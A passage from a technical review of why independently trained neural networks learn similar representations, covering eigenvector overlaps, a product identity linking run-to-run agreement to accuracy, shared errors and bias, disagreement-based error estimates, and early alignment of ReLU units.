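The threshold arises because a finite sample spreads unevenly across directions. Even if all true variances equal one, the variances measured along the sample's singular vectors range up to (1 + √γ)². When θ is above √γ, the strong direction produces a measured variance of (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), which exceeds that limit. The two values are equal at θ = √γ, and for weaker directions the sample's leading singular vector reflects only the largest of many chance fluctuations.

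When θ = 2 and γ = 0.5, as with 400 examples in 200 dimensions, sampling noise alone produces variances up to 2.91, while the strong direction produces 3.75. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is (1 − 0.125)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.7.

For two independent samples, the squared cosine between their leading vectors is the product of each vector's squared cosine with the true direction. Each leading vector has a part along the true direction and an error perpendicular to it. The two errors point in unrelated directions, so only the parts along the true direction contribute to the dot product. In the example, the squared cosine between the two vectors is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Each vector is 33 degrees from the true direction and 46 degrees from the other. Two autoencoders with a single hidden unit would differ by the same angle.

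The following values are calculations from the formula at γ = 0.5:

| Excess variance θ | Squared cosine with the true direction | Squared cosine between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The condition θ > √γ also means that n must exceed d/θ². With d = 200, detecting a direction with θ = 2 requires more than 50 examples, and detecting one with θ = 0.5 requires more than 800. Regression has no such threshold. Its correlation ρ* is above zero with any number of examples, because the labels carry information about the teacher's direction even when the inputs don't.

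### Overlaps when many directions differ

Real data rarely have one strong direction and an otherwise flat spectrum. For inputs with an arbitrary covariance, Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, find the average squared cosine between any singular vector of one sample and any singular vector of an independent second sample. This average can be read as a sum over all true directions, where each term is the product of the two sample vectors' squared cosines with that direction. It extends the multiplication rule from the previous example to a whole spectrum. The final formula requires only the sample eigenvalues, not the true covariance.

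If the true variances are nearly equal, the formula simplifies. Let v be the variance of the true input variances around their average of one, and let λ and λ′ here be measured variances along two sample vectors, on the same scale. The average squared cosine is then approximately

(1/d) × [1 + v(λ − 1)(λ′ − 1)/γ²]

Suppose the true variances have a standard deviation of 10%, so v = 0.01, and γ = 0.5. Two vectors from the top of the spectrum then have an average squared cosine about 15% above chance, while for one vector from the top and one from the bottom it is about 7% below chance. At d = 200 the leading vectors reach a squared cosine of only about 0.006, so modest differences in variance bring the two datasets only slightly closer to sharing a basis.

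Bun and colleagues tested the theory on the daily returns of 300 American stocks. They split the years 2004 to 2013 into two periods and repeatedly selected 600 days from each. The vectors with the largest eigenvalues didn't match the prediction, and the paper suggests that these directions really changed over time. Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud (2025) support this explanation in *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods*, which extends the theory to samples that share some observations. When they simulated returns from one fixed correlation matrix, the theory fitted well except at the largest eigenvalues. With the actual returns, the discrepancies were strong when the two samples had few days in common. Two training sets from different periods can therefore have less similar singular vectors than the theory predicts, because the data no longer come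 from a single distribution.

### Single vectors and subspaces

Two datasets can share most of a subspace even when their individual singular vectors overlap little. If two directions have almost the same variance, the inputs determine the plane that contains them but hardly constrain the axes within it. For example, with two strong directions of θ = 10 each and γ = 0.5, a leading vector of one sample has about 90% of its squared length inside the other sample's leading plane. Its angle within that plane is arbitrary, so its average squared cosine with either of the other sample's two vectors is only about 0.45. This doesn't affect an autoencoder with two hidden units, which learns the whole plane, but it does affect an autoencoder with one unit, which can learn only one direction within it.

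The same distinction matters for comparisons of trained weights. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compare the principal directions of the weights in convolutional image classifiers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Some directions appeared in a different order when their eigenvalues were close. For the weights that combine channels (the outputs of different filters), they therefore compare whole covariance matrices, using a cosine-like score that accounts for both eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

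### Principal directions in trained first layers

In the linear network with one output, the teacher determines the input-side direction, and the input singular vectors affect only the error. In image classifiers, however, the first-layer weights reflect the principal directions of the images.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind for networks trained on labels unrelated to the inputs. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ_x, and the initial first-layer weights have no preferred direction. Let Σ_w be the covariance of a randomly chosen unit's trained weights, over all possible datasets and random starts. Then all directions within an eigenspace of Σ_x, which share one input variance, also share one variance in Σ_w. When the eigenvalues of Σ_x all differ, Σ_w and Σ_x have the same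 eigenvectors. The proof uses the fact that rotating the inputs within an eigenspace changes neither their distribution nor that of the initial weights, so it can't change the distribution of the trained weights. The result holds for any learning rate and for many architectures.

This doesn't imply that two runs agree. In the linear network with random labels, SNR is zero and the solution, X_a⁺ε_a, is only noise. Above the interpolation threshold, its covariance over many runs has exactly the eigenvectors of the input covariance, yet ρ* is zero because the errors in different runs are independent. The theorem applies to a single run only if the first layer is so wide that its units reproduce the whole distribution of trained weights. The rank-one linear network can't do this however wide it is, because all its units respond to the same direction.

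Maennel and colleagues found the predicted pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The filters of a simple convolutional network stayed close to the principal directions of the image patches throughout training, with both random and real labels. Their explanation for real labels is that a 3 × 3 pixel patch contains almost no information about the class of the whole image. In a larger test, they combined the filters of 70 networks trained on random labels. Several of the filters' principal directions each matched a single principal direction of the patches, and others each matched a weighted combination of two.

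Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the similarity between runs. For each principal direction of the image patches, they averaged the squared dot product with all first-layer filters, and they called the resulting list the energy profile. Between VGG-11 classifiers with different random seeds, the profiles had correlations of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The correlation with the initial weights was near zero. Even between VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which have different architectures, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.92. Between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels, they were 0.90 to 0.96.

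These similarities don't arise because the task requires a particular first layer. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of deep networks at its random starting values, and performance hardly changed. They explain the common profile with a linear convolutional network that averages its filter outputs over the whole image. They assume that labels are uncorrelated with the individual patch components, so that the network fits only the small chance correlations in a finite dataset. If sᵢ is the typical size of the patches' component along direction i, η the step size and t the number of steps, the energy profile is proportional to

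[1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ] / sᵢ

plus a term that vanishes for small initial weights. This has the same form as the growth of label noise in Advani and Saxe's analysis. Early in training the profile is proportional to sᵢ, and at the end to 1/sᵢ. For two directions with sizes 10 and 1 and a step size of 0.005, the stronger direction has ten times the energy component of the weaker one after the first step. After 100 steps the weaker direction is ahead by a factor of four, and in the end by a factor of ten. At intermediate times, the profile rises with sᵢ for weak directions and falls for strong ones. Maennel and colleagues had observed such a rise and fall in their experiments but had only an informal explanation.

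According to this theory, a correlation of 0.99 between energy profiles is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears. The profile omits the signs of the weights and any relation between different principal directions. Two runs that fit unrelated chance correlations can have the same expected profile even if their weights are uncorrelated. The experiments also vary the seed but use the same training images.

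Fresh images would probably change little for a convolutional first layer, because it sees very many patches. A 3 × 3 patch with three colors has 27 numbers, and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images contain more than 20 million such patches. Neighboring patches are similar, but even if each image counted as only one independent patch, γ would be about 0.001. The formula for one strong direction then gives a squared cosine of about 0.94 between two samples' estimates of a direction with just 20% more variance than the rest. The shared-basis assumption is much more realistic for convolutional first layers than for the isotropic inputs of the theorem. A fully connected first layer receives all 3,072 numbers of an image and has γ = 0.12 with the same data, so two samples share only the stronger directions.

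Guth and Ménard's comparisons across datasets also suggest that new images matter little. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with all images at the same resolution, and found similar principal directions for the spatial patterns of the filters. The later layers shared one set of patterns, and the first layer had a different set. In the first layer, all networks share the same pixel coordinates, so principal directions can be compared directly between runs. In later layers, each network's hidden units define their own axes, so the comparison requires a rotation that matches the hidden activities of the two networks.

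The number of hidden units limits this comparison just as the number of examples limits the comparison of datasets. Guth and Ménard treat each unit's weights as one sample from a distribution. For a layer with half as many inputs as units, γ is again 0.5, and a principal direction counts as learned only if its variance exceeds 2.91 times the variance of the initial weights. They discard directions below this limit as left over from the random initialization.

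Individual units can remain different even when the principal directions agree. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* tracks the weights of a network with seven hidden layers as it trains on CIFAR-10. Training mainly amplified each unit's weights along a few principal directions and left the units' relative positions almost unchanged. Undoing the amplification nearly recovered the initial weights. In such a network, the random initialization determines where each unit lies along the principal directions, much as it determines r in the linear network.

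## Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Two linear runs agree because both have moved toward the same teacher, so how well each has learned the teacher limits how closely they can match. In high dimensions, the run-to-run correlation is the product of the two runs' cosines with the teacher:

ρ* = cos(w_a, w*) · cos(w_b, w*)

To derive this, let t be the unit vector along w*, and let c_a be the cosine between w_a and w*. Rescaled to length one, run a's solution is

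w_a/|w_a| = c_a t + √(1 − c_a²) q_a

where q_a is a unit vector perpendicular to t. Run b has the same form, so the cosine between the runs is

c_a c_b + √(1 − c_a²) √(1 − c_b²) (q_a·q_b)

The last term is negligible when d is large. Rotating the input space around the axis t changes neither the distribution of Gaussian inputs nor the labels, which depend on the inputs only through w*·x. q_a is therefore equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to t, and so is q_b. The two are independent because the datasets are independent. Their dot product has mean zero and typical size 1/√(d − 1), or about 0.07 at d = 200.

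This argument holds on both sides of the interpolation threshold, even without shared singular vectors. It also covers ridge regression and early stopping, since neither favors any direction in input space.

With equal sample sizes, the run-to-run correlation ρ* is the square of each run's cosine with the teacher. At α = 2 and SNR = 5, a correlation of 0.83 means a cosine of 0.91 with the teacher, so each run is 24 degrees from the teacher and 34 degrees from the other run. We can therefore estimate a run's angle from the teacher using only the angle between runs. If the runs differ in quality, three are enough to estimate each one's cosine with the teacher, because c_a² = ρ_ab ρ_ac / ρ_bc, where c_a is run a's cosine with the teacher and ρ_ab is the correlation between runs a and b. Averaging runs raises the squared cosine with the teacher from 0.83 for one run to 0.91 for two and 0.98 for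 ten. All of these results depend on the runs having independent errors.

### Is alignment decoupled from test error?

The identity seems to conflict with one of Umar and Laio's main conclusions, that alignment is decoupled from generalization error (the error on new examples). They point to two patterns in the linear network. Above the threshold, a higher SNR increases alignment but leaves generalization error unchanged. Far below the threshold, a higher SNR increases both.

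Both patterns follow from the formulas if the noise variance stays fixed and the SNR rises because the teacher's weights get larger. With a noise variance of 1, raising the SNR from 1 to 5 at α = 2 leaves the test error at 2 but raises ρ* from 0.50 to 0.83. At α = 0.1, the same increase raises the test error from 2.0 to 5.6 and ρ* from 0.05 to 0.08.

However, these errors are not directly comparable, because the teacher with SNR = 5 contributes five times as much variance to the labels as the teacher with SNR = 1. At α = 2, the excess error (the test error minus the label noise) is 1 in both cases. That is only a fifth of the signal variance at SNR = 5, but all of it at SNR = 1, where the network predicts no better than one that always outputs zero. The excess error of this all-zero predictor, which Hastie and colleagues call the null risk, is therefore the natural unit for comparing the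 two cases.

Let e be the excess error divided by the signal variance. The relation between e and ρ* is our own calculation, not a result that Umar and Laio give. If ℓ is the length of w_a relative to the teacher and c is its cosine with the teacher, then

e = |w_a − w*|²/|w*|² = 1 + ℓ² − 2ℓc

The product ℓc is the share of the teacher that the run has recovered along the teacher's own direction. Above the threshold it averages 1. Below, it averages α, because the data cover only that share of the input directions. Substituting these values and c² = ρ* gives

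ρ* = 1/(1 + e)  for α > 1

ρ* = α²/(2α − 1 + e)  for α < 1

Above the threshold, then, relative error e and alignment ρ* determine each other, whatever the SNR and sample size. Below it, a larger e still always means a smaller ρ* at any fixed α. The reversal at α = 0.1 disappears in relative error, where e is 1.01 at SNR = 1 and 0.92 at SNR = 5, so the more aligned networks are also more accurate relative to their task.

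The part of the claim that survives concerns changes in sample size below the threshold. These values are for d = 200 and SNR = 5:

| Examples | Relative excess error e | ρ* | e after the best rescaling of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 111 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 142 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Networks trained on 62 and 142 examples are equally accurate, but their alignment differs by almost a factor of two. Between 111 and 142 examples, more data makes the networks less accurate but more alike. Accuracy and alignment diverge more clearly at SNR = 1, where every additional example up to the threshold increases the error. The networks there are always worse than the all-zero predictor, but their alignment still rises until α = 0.59.

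Test error and alignment separate because test error depends on both the length and the direction of W2W1, while alignment depends only on direction. Below the threshold, additional examples can improve the direction while fitted noise makes the solution too long. The last column of the table shows the relative error after multiplying each network's output by the best single number. This error is 1 − c², which equals 1 − ρ* at every sample size. "Decoupled" is therefore too strong a word for the linear network, because alignment determines the error in direction exactly, though not the scale of the output.

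### When accuracy leaves the representation free

The link between the two kinds of agreement also depends on the small random initialization, which makes the hidden layer a copy of the output up to scale. Test error depends only on the product W2W1, as Braun and colleagues stress. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and still have unrelated hidden layers if nothing in training selects the representation.

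*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a nonlinear case in which 20 pairs of networks had different training histories, and both members of each pair then received the same further training for 10,000 updates. Their average accuracies ended at 98.6% and 98.5%, but a score for the remaining difference between their hidden layers stayed at 0.153, with a confidence interval well above zero. Their predictions differed on 2.74% of inputs, close to the maximum possible of 2.91%, which is the sum of their error rates. At most about an eighth of either network's errors can therefore have been on inputs that the other also got wrong. The networks' errors were largely separate, as in the linear theory, although their representations still reflected their histories.

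### A less accurate network that is more informative

Umar and Laio also compare a linear network with a ReLU network trained on the same datasets. Both have 200 inputs and 20 hidden units, the teacher is linear with SNR = 5, and the results are averaged over 20 experiments. The linear network has lower test error at every sample size except around its own threshold, n = 200. Yet the conditional copula entropy (CCE) from the ReLU network to the linear one is higher than in the opposite direction, so neighbors in the ReLU network's hidden layer predict neighbors in the linear network's hidden layer better than the reverse. Both CCE values fall to zero at n = 200 and have another local minimum at n = 4,000, where the number of examples equals the number of first-layer weights and the ReLU network reaches its threshold.

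Umar and Laio attribute the difference to the greater expressivity of nonlinear networks, and conclude that task performance is a poor proxy for the quality of a representation. The observation supports the narrower conclusion that a layer recording more about the input will usually predict the neighbors of a layer recording less, even if the extra information is useless. All 20 hidden units of the linear network respond to one input direction when the initial weights are small, whereas ReLU units can respond to many.

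Suppose one hidden layer records only w*·x, and another records w*·x and an irrelevant input direction with equal strength. Networks built on either layer can be perfectly accurate. We calculate a CCE of 0.41 from the first layer to the second, while the CCE from the second to the first grows without limit as the test set gets larger. The second layer is more informative in this sense, but it contains no more information about the teacher, because a linear teacher's output depends only on w*·x.

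Because both networks were trained on the same datasets and fit the same noisy labels, one may be informative about the other partly because both have learned the same label noise. The comparison still shows that the less accurate of two networks can be the more informative about the other.

### Do networks that generalize resemble each other more?

The idea that good networks resemble each other goes back at least to Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018). In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, they trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, either with the true labels or with one fixed set of random labels. They compared hidden layers using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of units in two networks that correlate most strongly. Both groups were equally consistent in early layers, but in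 later layers the networks trained on true labels were much more alike. Networks that had memorized random labels resembled each other no more than they resembled networks trained on the true ones.

In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues varied the width of the networks. Wider networks were more similar to each other and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between networks was −0.96. They suggested that this distance might predict test accuracy without a validation set. But both quantities changed with width, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity would be correlated with accuracy among networks of the same width.

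All the networks in a group had the same training data, including the same random labels, and differed in their random initial weights. In the linear theory, two networks that start with small weights and train on identical inputs with identical random labels reach the same minimum-norm solution, so their cosine is one although they have learned nothing true. With separate random labels, it would be zero. The memorizing classifiers differed even though they shared labels, so their diversity must come from something the linear network lacks, such as many different ways to fit the same labels. Because the networks shared their data, the experiment doesn't measure whether runs on fresh data learn the same things.

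Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the claim in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*. They measured how well a linear regression could predict one pretrained vision model's features from another's. Alignment within groups of models rose steadily with the group's accuracy on ImageNet, and models more closely aligned with the most accurate one were generally more accurate. The product identity predicts this second pattern. If a reference run has cosine c_ref with the teacher, every other run's cosine with the reference is c_ref times its own cosine with the teacher, so ranking runs by either cosine gives the same order. The pattern could also arise if good models shared some of the reference model's mistakes, which the similarity scores alone can't rule out.

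### Errors that both runs share

The product identity fails when the two runs share an error, because q_a and q_b then point partly in the same direction. Suppose the target is a vector of length one, and each run learns the target plus a shared error of squared length 0.5 and its own independent error of squared length 0.2. The target, the shared error and the two independent errors are all perpendicular to one another. The dot product of the two solutions is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and each has squared length 1.7. Their cosine is therefore 1.5/1.7 = 0.88, but each run's squared cosine with the target is only 1/1.7 = 0.59. If we assumed that all the errors were independent, we would use the run-to-run cosine to estimate this squared cosine and get 0.88.

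More data makes agreement between runs more misleading. As the independent errors shrink to zero, the cosine between runs goes to one, but the squared cosine with the target rises only to 1/1.5 = 0.67. Averaging many runs also brings the squared cosine with the target only to 0.67. Statisticians call the shared error bias and the spread between runs variance. Agreement is evidence of low variance, but the runs alone contain no information about the bias.

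Biased labels can cause such an error. If annotators consistently let an irrelevant feature influence their judgment, the labels follow a teacher w* + s instead of w*, and both runs learn s more accurately with more examples.

A model class that can't express the rule has a similar effect. Hastie and colleagues analyze linear regression in which the labels depend on some inputs the model never receives. If the missing inputs are independent of the observed ones, their contribution acts as extra label noise during training and leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose the observed inputs carry half of the signal variance, the SNR for the full signal is 5, and there are ten examples per observed input. The effective SNR is then 2.5/(1 + 2.5) = 0.71. We calculate a correlation of 0.87 between the outputs of two runs, but a squared correlation of only 0.43 with the full rule. With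 unlimited data, the correlation between runs rises to 1 and the squared correlation with the full rule rises to 0.5.

The correctly specified linear network has no bias above its threshold. Below the threshold, the average solution over many datasets is αw*, which points in the same direction as the teacher w* but is too short. This shared error in scale doesn't affect the runs' cosine with the teacher or with each other.

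Image classifiers usually have more bias than variance, as Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 images and trained one network on each, much like the two runs considered here. Half the squared distance between the two outputs estimates the variance, and subtracting this from the test error leaves the bias. As the networks became wider, the bias fell steadily, while the variance first rose and then fell. On images from a different distribution, most of the loss in accuracy came from bias. Two runs could therefore become much less accurate on unfamiliar images without disagreeing much more. The bias estimate also includes noise in the test labels, so it somewhat overstates the error the networks share.

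### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Two classifiers that each have error rate ε can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a fraction 2ε of them. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) followed up an observation by Nakkiran and Bansal that the disagreement rate is usually close to ε. For residual networks trained on separate halves of an image dataset, the test error was typically 90% to 100% of the disagreement rate. When the runs used the same training images and differed only in their starting weights or data order, the test error was up to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so sharing data made the networks agree somewhat more than their accuracy justified.

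Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two runs agree equals the accuracy of a single run, on average, if the ensemble of possible runs is calibrated. This means that a label chosen by a given share of runs is correct that same share of the time. Suppose that on certain inputs 80% of runs choose one label and 20% another, and that these labels are correct 80% and 20% of the time. Two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a single run is correct with the same probability. But if every run chose the first label, they would never disagree and would still be wrong 20% of the time. The calibration assumption excludes such shared errors.

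*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows why the calibration assumption is hard to rely on. Calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Large language models often make the same errors, although they aren't independent runs on fresh data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines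 AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Overlapping training text could cause the shared errors, but so could misleading options or mistakes in the answer key.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because all forecasters face the same unpredictable outcomes, so the comparison with humans is more informative than the 0.77 alone.

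Shared errors also undermine methods that treat agreement as a sign of truth. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to grade others overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

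## ReLU networks and image classifiers

The formula for the run-to-run correlation ρ* does not give a value for a ReLU network, whose hidden units can respond to many input directions. Two qualitative predictions still apply. Cleaner labels should make two runs more alike, and agreement should be weakest where the network can only just fit its training data.

### A linear teacher and 20 ReLU units

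To test both predictions, Umar and Laio kept the linear teacher, the Gaussian inputs and the training procedure, but used a network with 20 ReLU hidden units. The network had 200 input units, and so 4,000 first-layer weights. They trained pairs of networks on independent datasets, measured the conditional copula entropy (CCE) on 10,000 test inputs and averaged over 50 repetitions. The CCE rose with the SNR at both small and large sample sizes. It had a sharp minimum near a sample size of n = 4,000, where the test error peaked.

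In the linear network, the minimum is at n = 200 regardless of width. In a ReLU network the width matters, because units with different weights are active on different examples, so changing one unit's weights affects a different set of outputs from changing another's. The network can therefore use most of its 4,000 weights to fit separate labels, including their noise. At n = 4,000 and SNR = 5, the linear formula gives a correlation of 0.99 and a CCE of 1.45, but the ReLU networks agree least at that sample size.

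The CCE also stayed positive at the minimum, with a value that depended on the SNR, and the test error stayed finite. Umar and Laio conclude that the two hidden layers still share some information there. Part of the remaining CCE may come from the size of the layers alone. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space overlap by about a tenth, so inputs that are neighbors in one tend to be slightly closer than average in the other. By a rough calculation, two random linear layers with 20 units each have a CCE of about 0.03. This baseline could be measured directly on untrained networks. It can't explain all of the remaining CCE, because it wouldn't change with the SNR.

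With more than 4,000 examples, the test error hardly depended on the SNR, although the CCE did. As in the linear network, dividing the error by the signal variance should remove this mismatch.

### Classifiers on separate halves of the images

For CIFAR-10, Umar and Laio used a small convolutional network with four convolutional layers and about 10,000 weights. They trained the two networks in each pair on non-overlapping subsets of 100 to 25,000 images. To add label noise, they gave each training label a chosen probability of being replaced by a random one before training, and left the test labels clean. For MNIST, they trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on separate halves of 30,000 images each.

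Pairs with less label noise agreed better, both above and below the interpolation threshold, and the CCE was lowest near the threshold. The test error peaked there even without added noise, perhaps because some of the original labels are wrong. The MNIST results, which Umar and Laio call preliminary, were similar. In both experiments they compared the last hidden layer, which is also the first layer in the MNIST network but the fourth in the convolutional network, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't directly concern first-layer weights.

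However, the two classifiers in each pair started from the same initial weights and were trained on different data. Most earlier studies instead used the same data and different initial weights.

Before training, such a pair has identical hidden layers and the highest possible CCE. Training on different images then makes the networks diverge. A high CCE at the end can mean that both learned the same thing, or that neither moved far from the common start. Distance from that start could also explain both reported patterns, the dip in CCE at the threshold and its fall with label noise. Fitting noisy labels near the threshold probably requires large changes to the weights, and noisier labels probably require larger ones.

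There is no control in which the two networks in a pair start from independent initial weights and train on the same separate subsets. Untrained pairs with independent initial weights would supply a baseline. When the initial weights are very small, we expect shared and independent initializations to give nearly the same CCE, at least in the linear network. Initial weights of ordinary size can affect the trained network much more, as in the lazy regime.

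### Where ReLU units turn first

Small starting weights give a theoretical reason to expect agreement between ReLU networks too. In the linear network, every hidden unit first turns toward the same vector c, the sum of all inputs weighted by their labels. A ReLU unit with incoming weights w receives this signal only from the examples that activate it:

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples with w·xᵢ > 0

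As the unit turns, some examples switch off and others switch on, so its target changes. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that a unit with a positive output weight turns until w·D(w) is at a local maximum for weights of its length, and a unit with a negative output weight turns until it is at a local minimum. At these points w and D(w) lie along the same line, so the unit stops turning. A dataset has only finitely many such directions, which Boursier and Flammarion call extremal vectors. As in the linear network, the units reach these directions while their weights are still tiny.

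When a linear teacher labels the data, the units in a ReLU network can begin by turning toward only two opposite directions. Suppose that x and −x are equally likely and the labels have no noise. Replacing x by −x reverses the label, so the product yx stays the same. A ReLU unit without a bias term is active on exactly one of the two inputs, so with unlimited data every unit receives half of the overall average of yx, whichever way it points. Units with positive output weights turn toward this average and the others turn directly away from it, so two runs begin learning along the same line.

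The theorem requires initial weights below a size limit that depends on the dataset, output weights at least as large as each unit's incoming weights, and no saddle points in w·D(w). Even then, a unit that starts almost opposite to its target can take arbitrarily long to turn, and a unit that no example activates never moves. Early alignment can also prevent a network from reaching the lowest training error. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which this happens even to an infinitely wide network, because its units no longer cover all the necessary directions.

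Classifiers behave similarly if their classes are well separated. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) assume that the dot product of two inputs is positive if they have the same label and negative otherwise. Each unit then turns toward one of the two classes or becomes inactive. The first layer ends with a stable rank of at most 2, meaning that the sum of its squared singular values is at most twice the largest squared singular value. The proof needs starting weights that are exponentially small in the number of examples, far smaller than those used in practice. For their MNIST experiments, they drew the starting weights from an ordinary Gaussian with a small variance.

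### From early alignment to least squares

With a finite dataset, D(w) differs from its average over the distribution. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) proved in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the largest difference over all directions shrinks at least as fast as √(d log n / n), up to a constant. Once n is of order d log d, every extremal vector of the dataset is probably close to an extremal vector of the distribution. There is no such guarantee when n is no larger than d, and if all the inputs are perpendicular to one another, the number of extremal vectors grows like 2ⁿ.

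Early alignment doesn't settle where a run ends, so Boursier and Flammarion also followed training to its end for a noisy linear teacher. With n of order d³ log d, the network stops at

f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x)

where β₊ is the least-squares solution for the examples on the teacher's positive side, with w*·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the solution for the remaining examples. This holds for any width, even if the network has enough units to fit every label exactly.

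The theorem describes a single run. The step to two runs is our own inference:

1. Both datasets come from one distribution, so the units in both runs turn toward nearly the same two opposite directions.
2. From then on, each group of units behaves almost like one unit and grows until it reaches the least-squares solution for its half of the examples.
3. That solution is the teacher plus an error from the dataset's own label noise. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the cosine between the two runs' β₊ is SNR/(SNR + 1/(α/2 − 1)), the linear formula with half the sample ratio.
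4. With n of order d³ log d, the sample ratio α is of order d² log d, so the cosine is almost one. At d = 5, n = 5,000 and SNR = 5, it is 0.9996.
5. Nearly all active units in both runs point along β₊ or −β₋, so the hidden layers also match up to a rotation.

The assumptions are restrictive. Inputs nearly perpendicular to the teacher must never occur, which excludes Gaussian inputs, and each output weight must start at least twice as large as the unit's incoming weights. The mechanism also differs from the one in Umar and Laio's theorem, where training reaches the lowest possible error. Here an overparameterized network stops at a higher training error because, after early alignment, no units point in the directions needed to fit the noise.

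Experiments under looser conditions gave similar results. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, using a Gaussian initialization with tiny variance. With 500 examples, the network fitted the noise, and 69% of its units had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.9 with the least-squares solution for the full dataset. With 5,000 examples, it no longer fitted the noise, and 91% of its units were above 0.9. They compared each network with the least-squares solution for its own dataset, not with a second run.

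The change came at around 3,000 examples, although these networks have 50,000 first-layer weights. The number of weights therefore doesn't always predict how many examples it takes before a network stops fitting its labels. For very wide networks with small initial weights, agreement may be weakest far below n = 50,000, or may have no sharp minimum.

The required sample size grows quickly with dimension. If it is proportional to d³ log d, a requirement of 3,000 examples at d = 5 becomes about 630 million at d = 200. The theorem can't explain the agreement in Umar and Laio's ReLU experiment, where the minimum was at 4,000 examples.

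### When similar layers must have matching units

These theorems don't cover classifiers trained on natural images. In 2026, two groups of researchers asked what follows if two networks already agree in some respect, regardless of their initializations and datasets.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) derives matching units from similar layers. It calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activities before the ReLU into the other's, and strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from scale.

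Suppose the two hidden units of network A receive x₁ and x₂, and those of network B receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each pair is a linear function of the other, so the layers are weakly aligned. After the ReLU, A's activities bend along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, while B's bend along the two diagonals. The next layer receives weighted sums of these activities, and changing the weights can't move a bend to another line. If all the units affect the next layer, that layer can't be weakly aligned in A and B. So when two adjacent layers are both weakly aligned, the units in the earlier one must match.

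This applies only to units that a network uses, meaning that inputs fall on both sides of the unit's switching point and the next layer uses its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used units with which a network can solve it. Dividing this number by the layer's width gives the share of units that are guaranteed to match. By this measure a linear teacher is an extremely easy task, because two ReLU units are enough, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. With 20 hidden units, as in Umar and Laio's experiment, this guarantees a match for at most a tenth of them.

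A stronger condition makes agreement in the last layer enough for agreement in every layer. If no layer has redundant units, a match in one layer implies a match in the layer before it, and so on back to the first. Exceptions exist but have zero volume in the space of possible weights. However, training doesn't pick weights uniformly from that space, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favors the exceptions.

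Two runs on separate datasets never agree exactly, so the size of the disagreement matters. The bound on the share of mismatched units multiplies the squared error in the last layer by L² for every layer below it. If L were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate L for real networks, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound for two classifiers trained on 25,000 images each.

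### One function, many geometries

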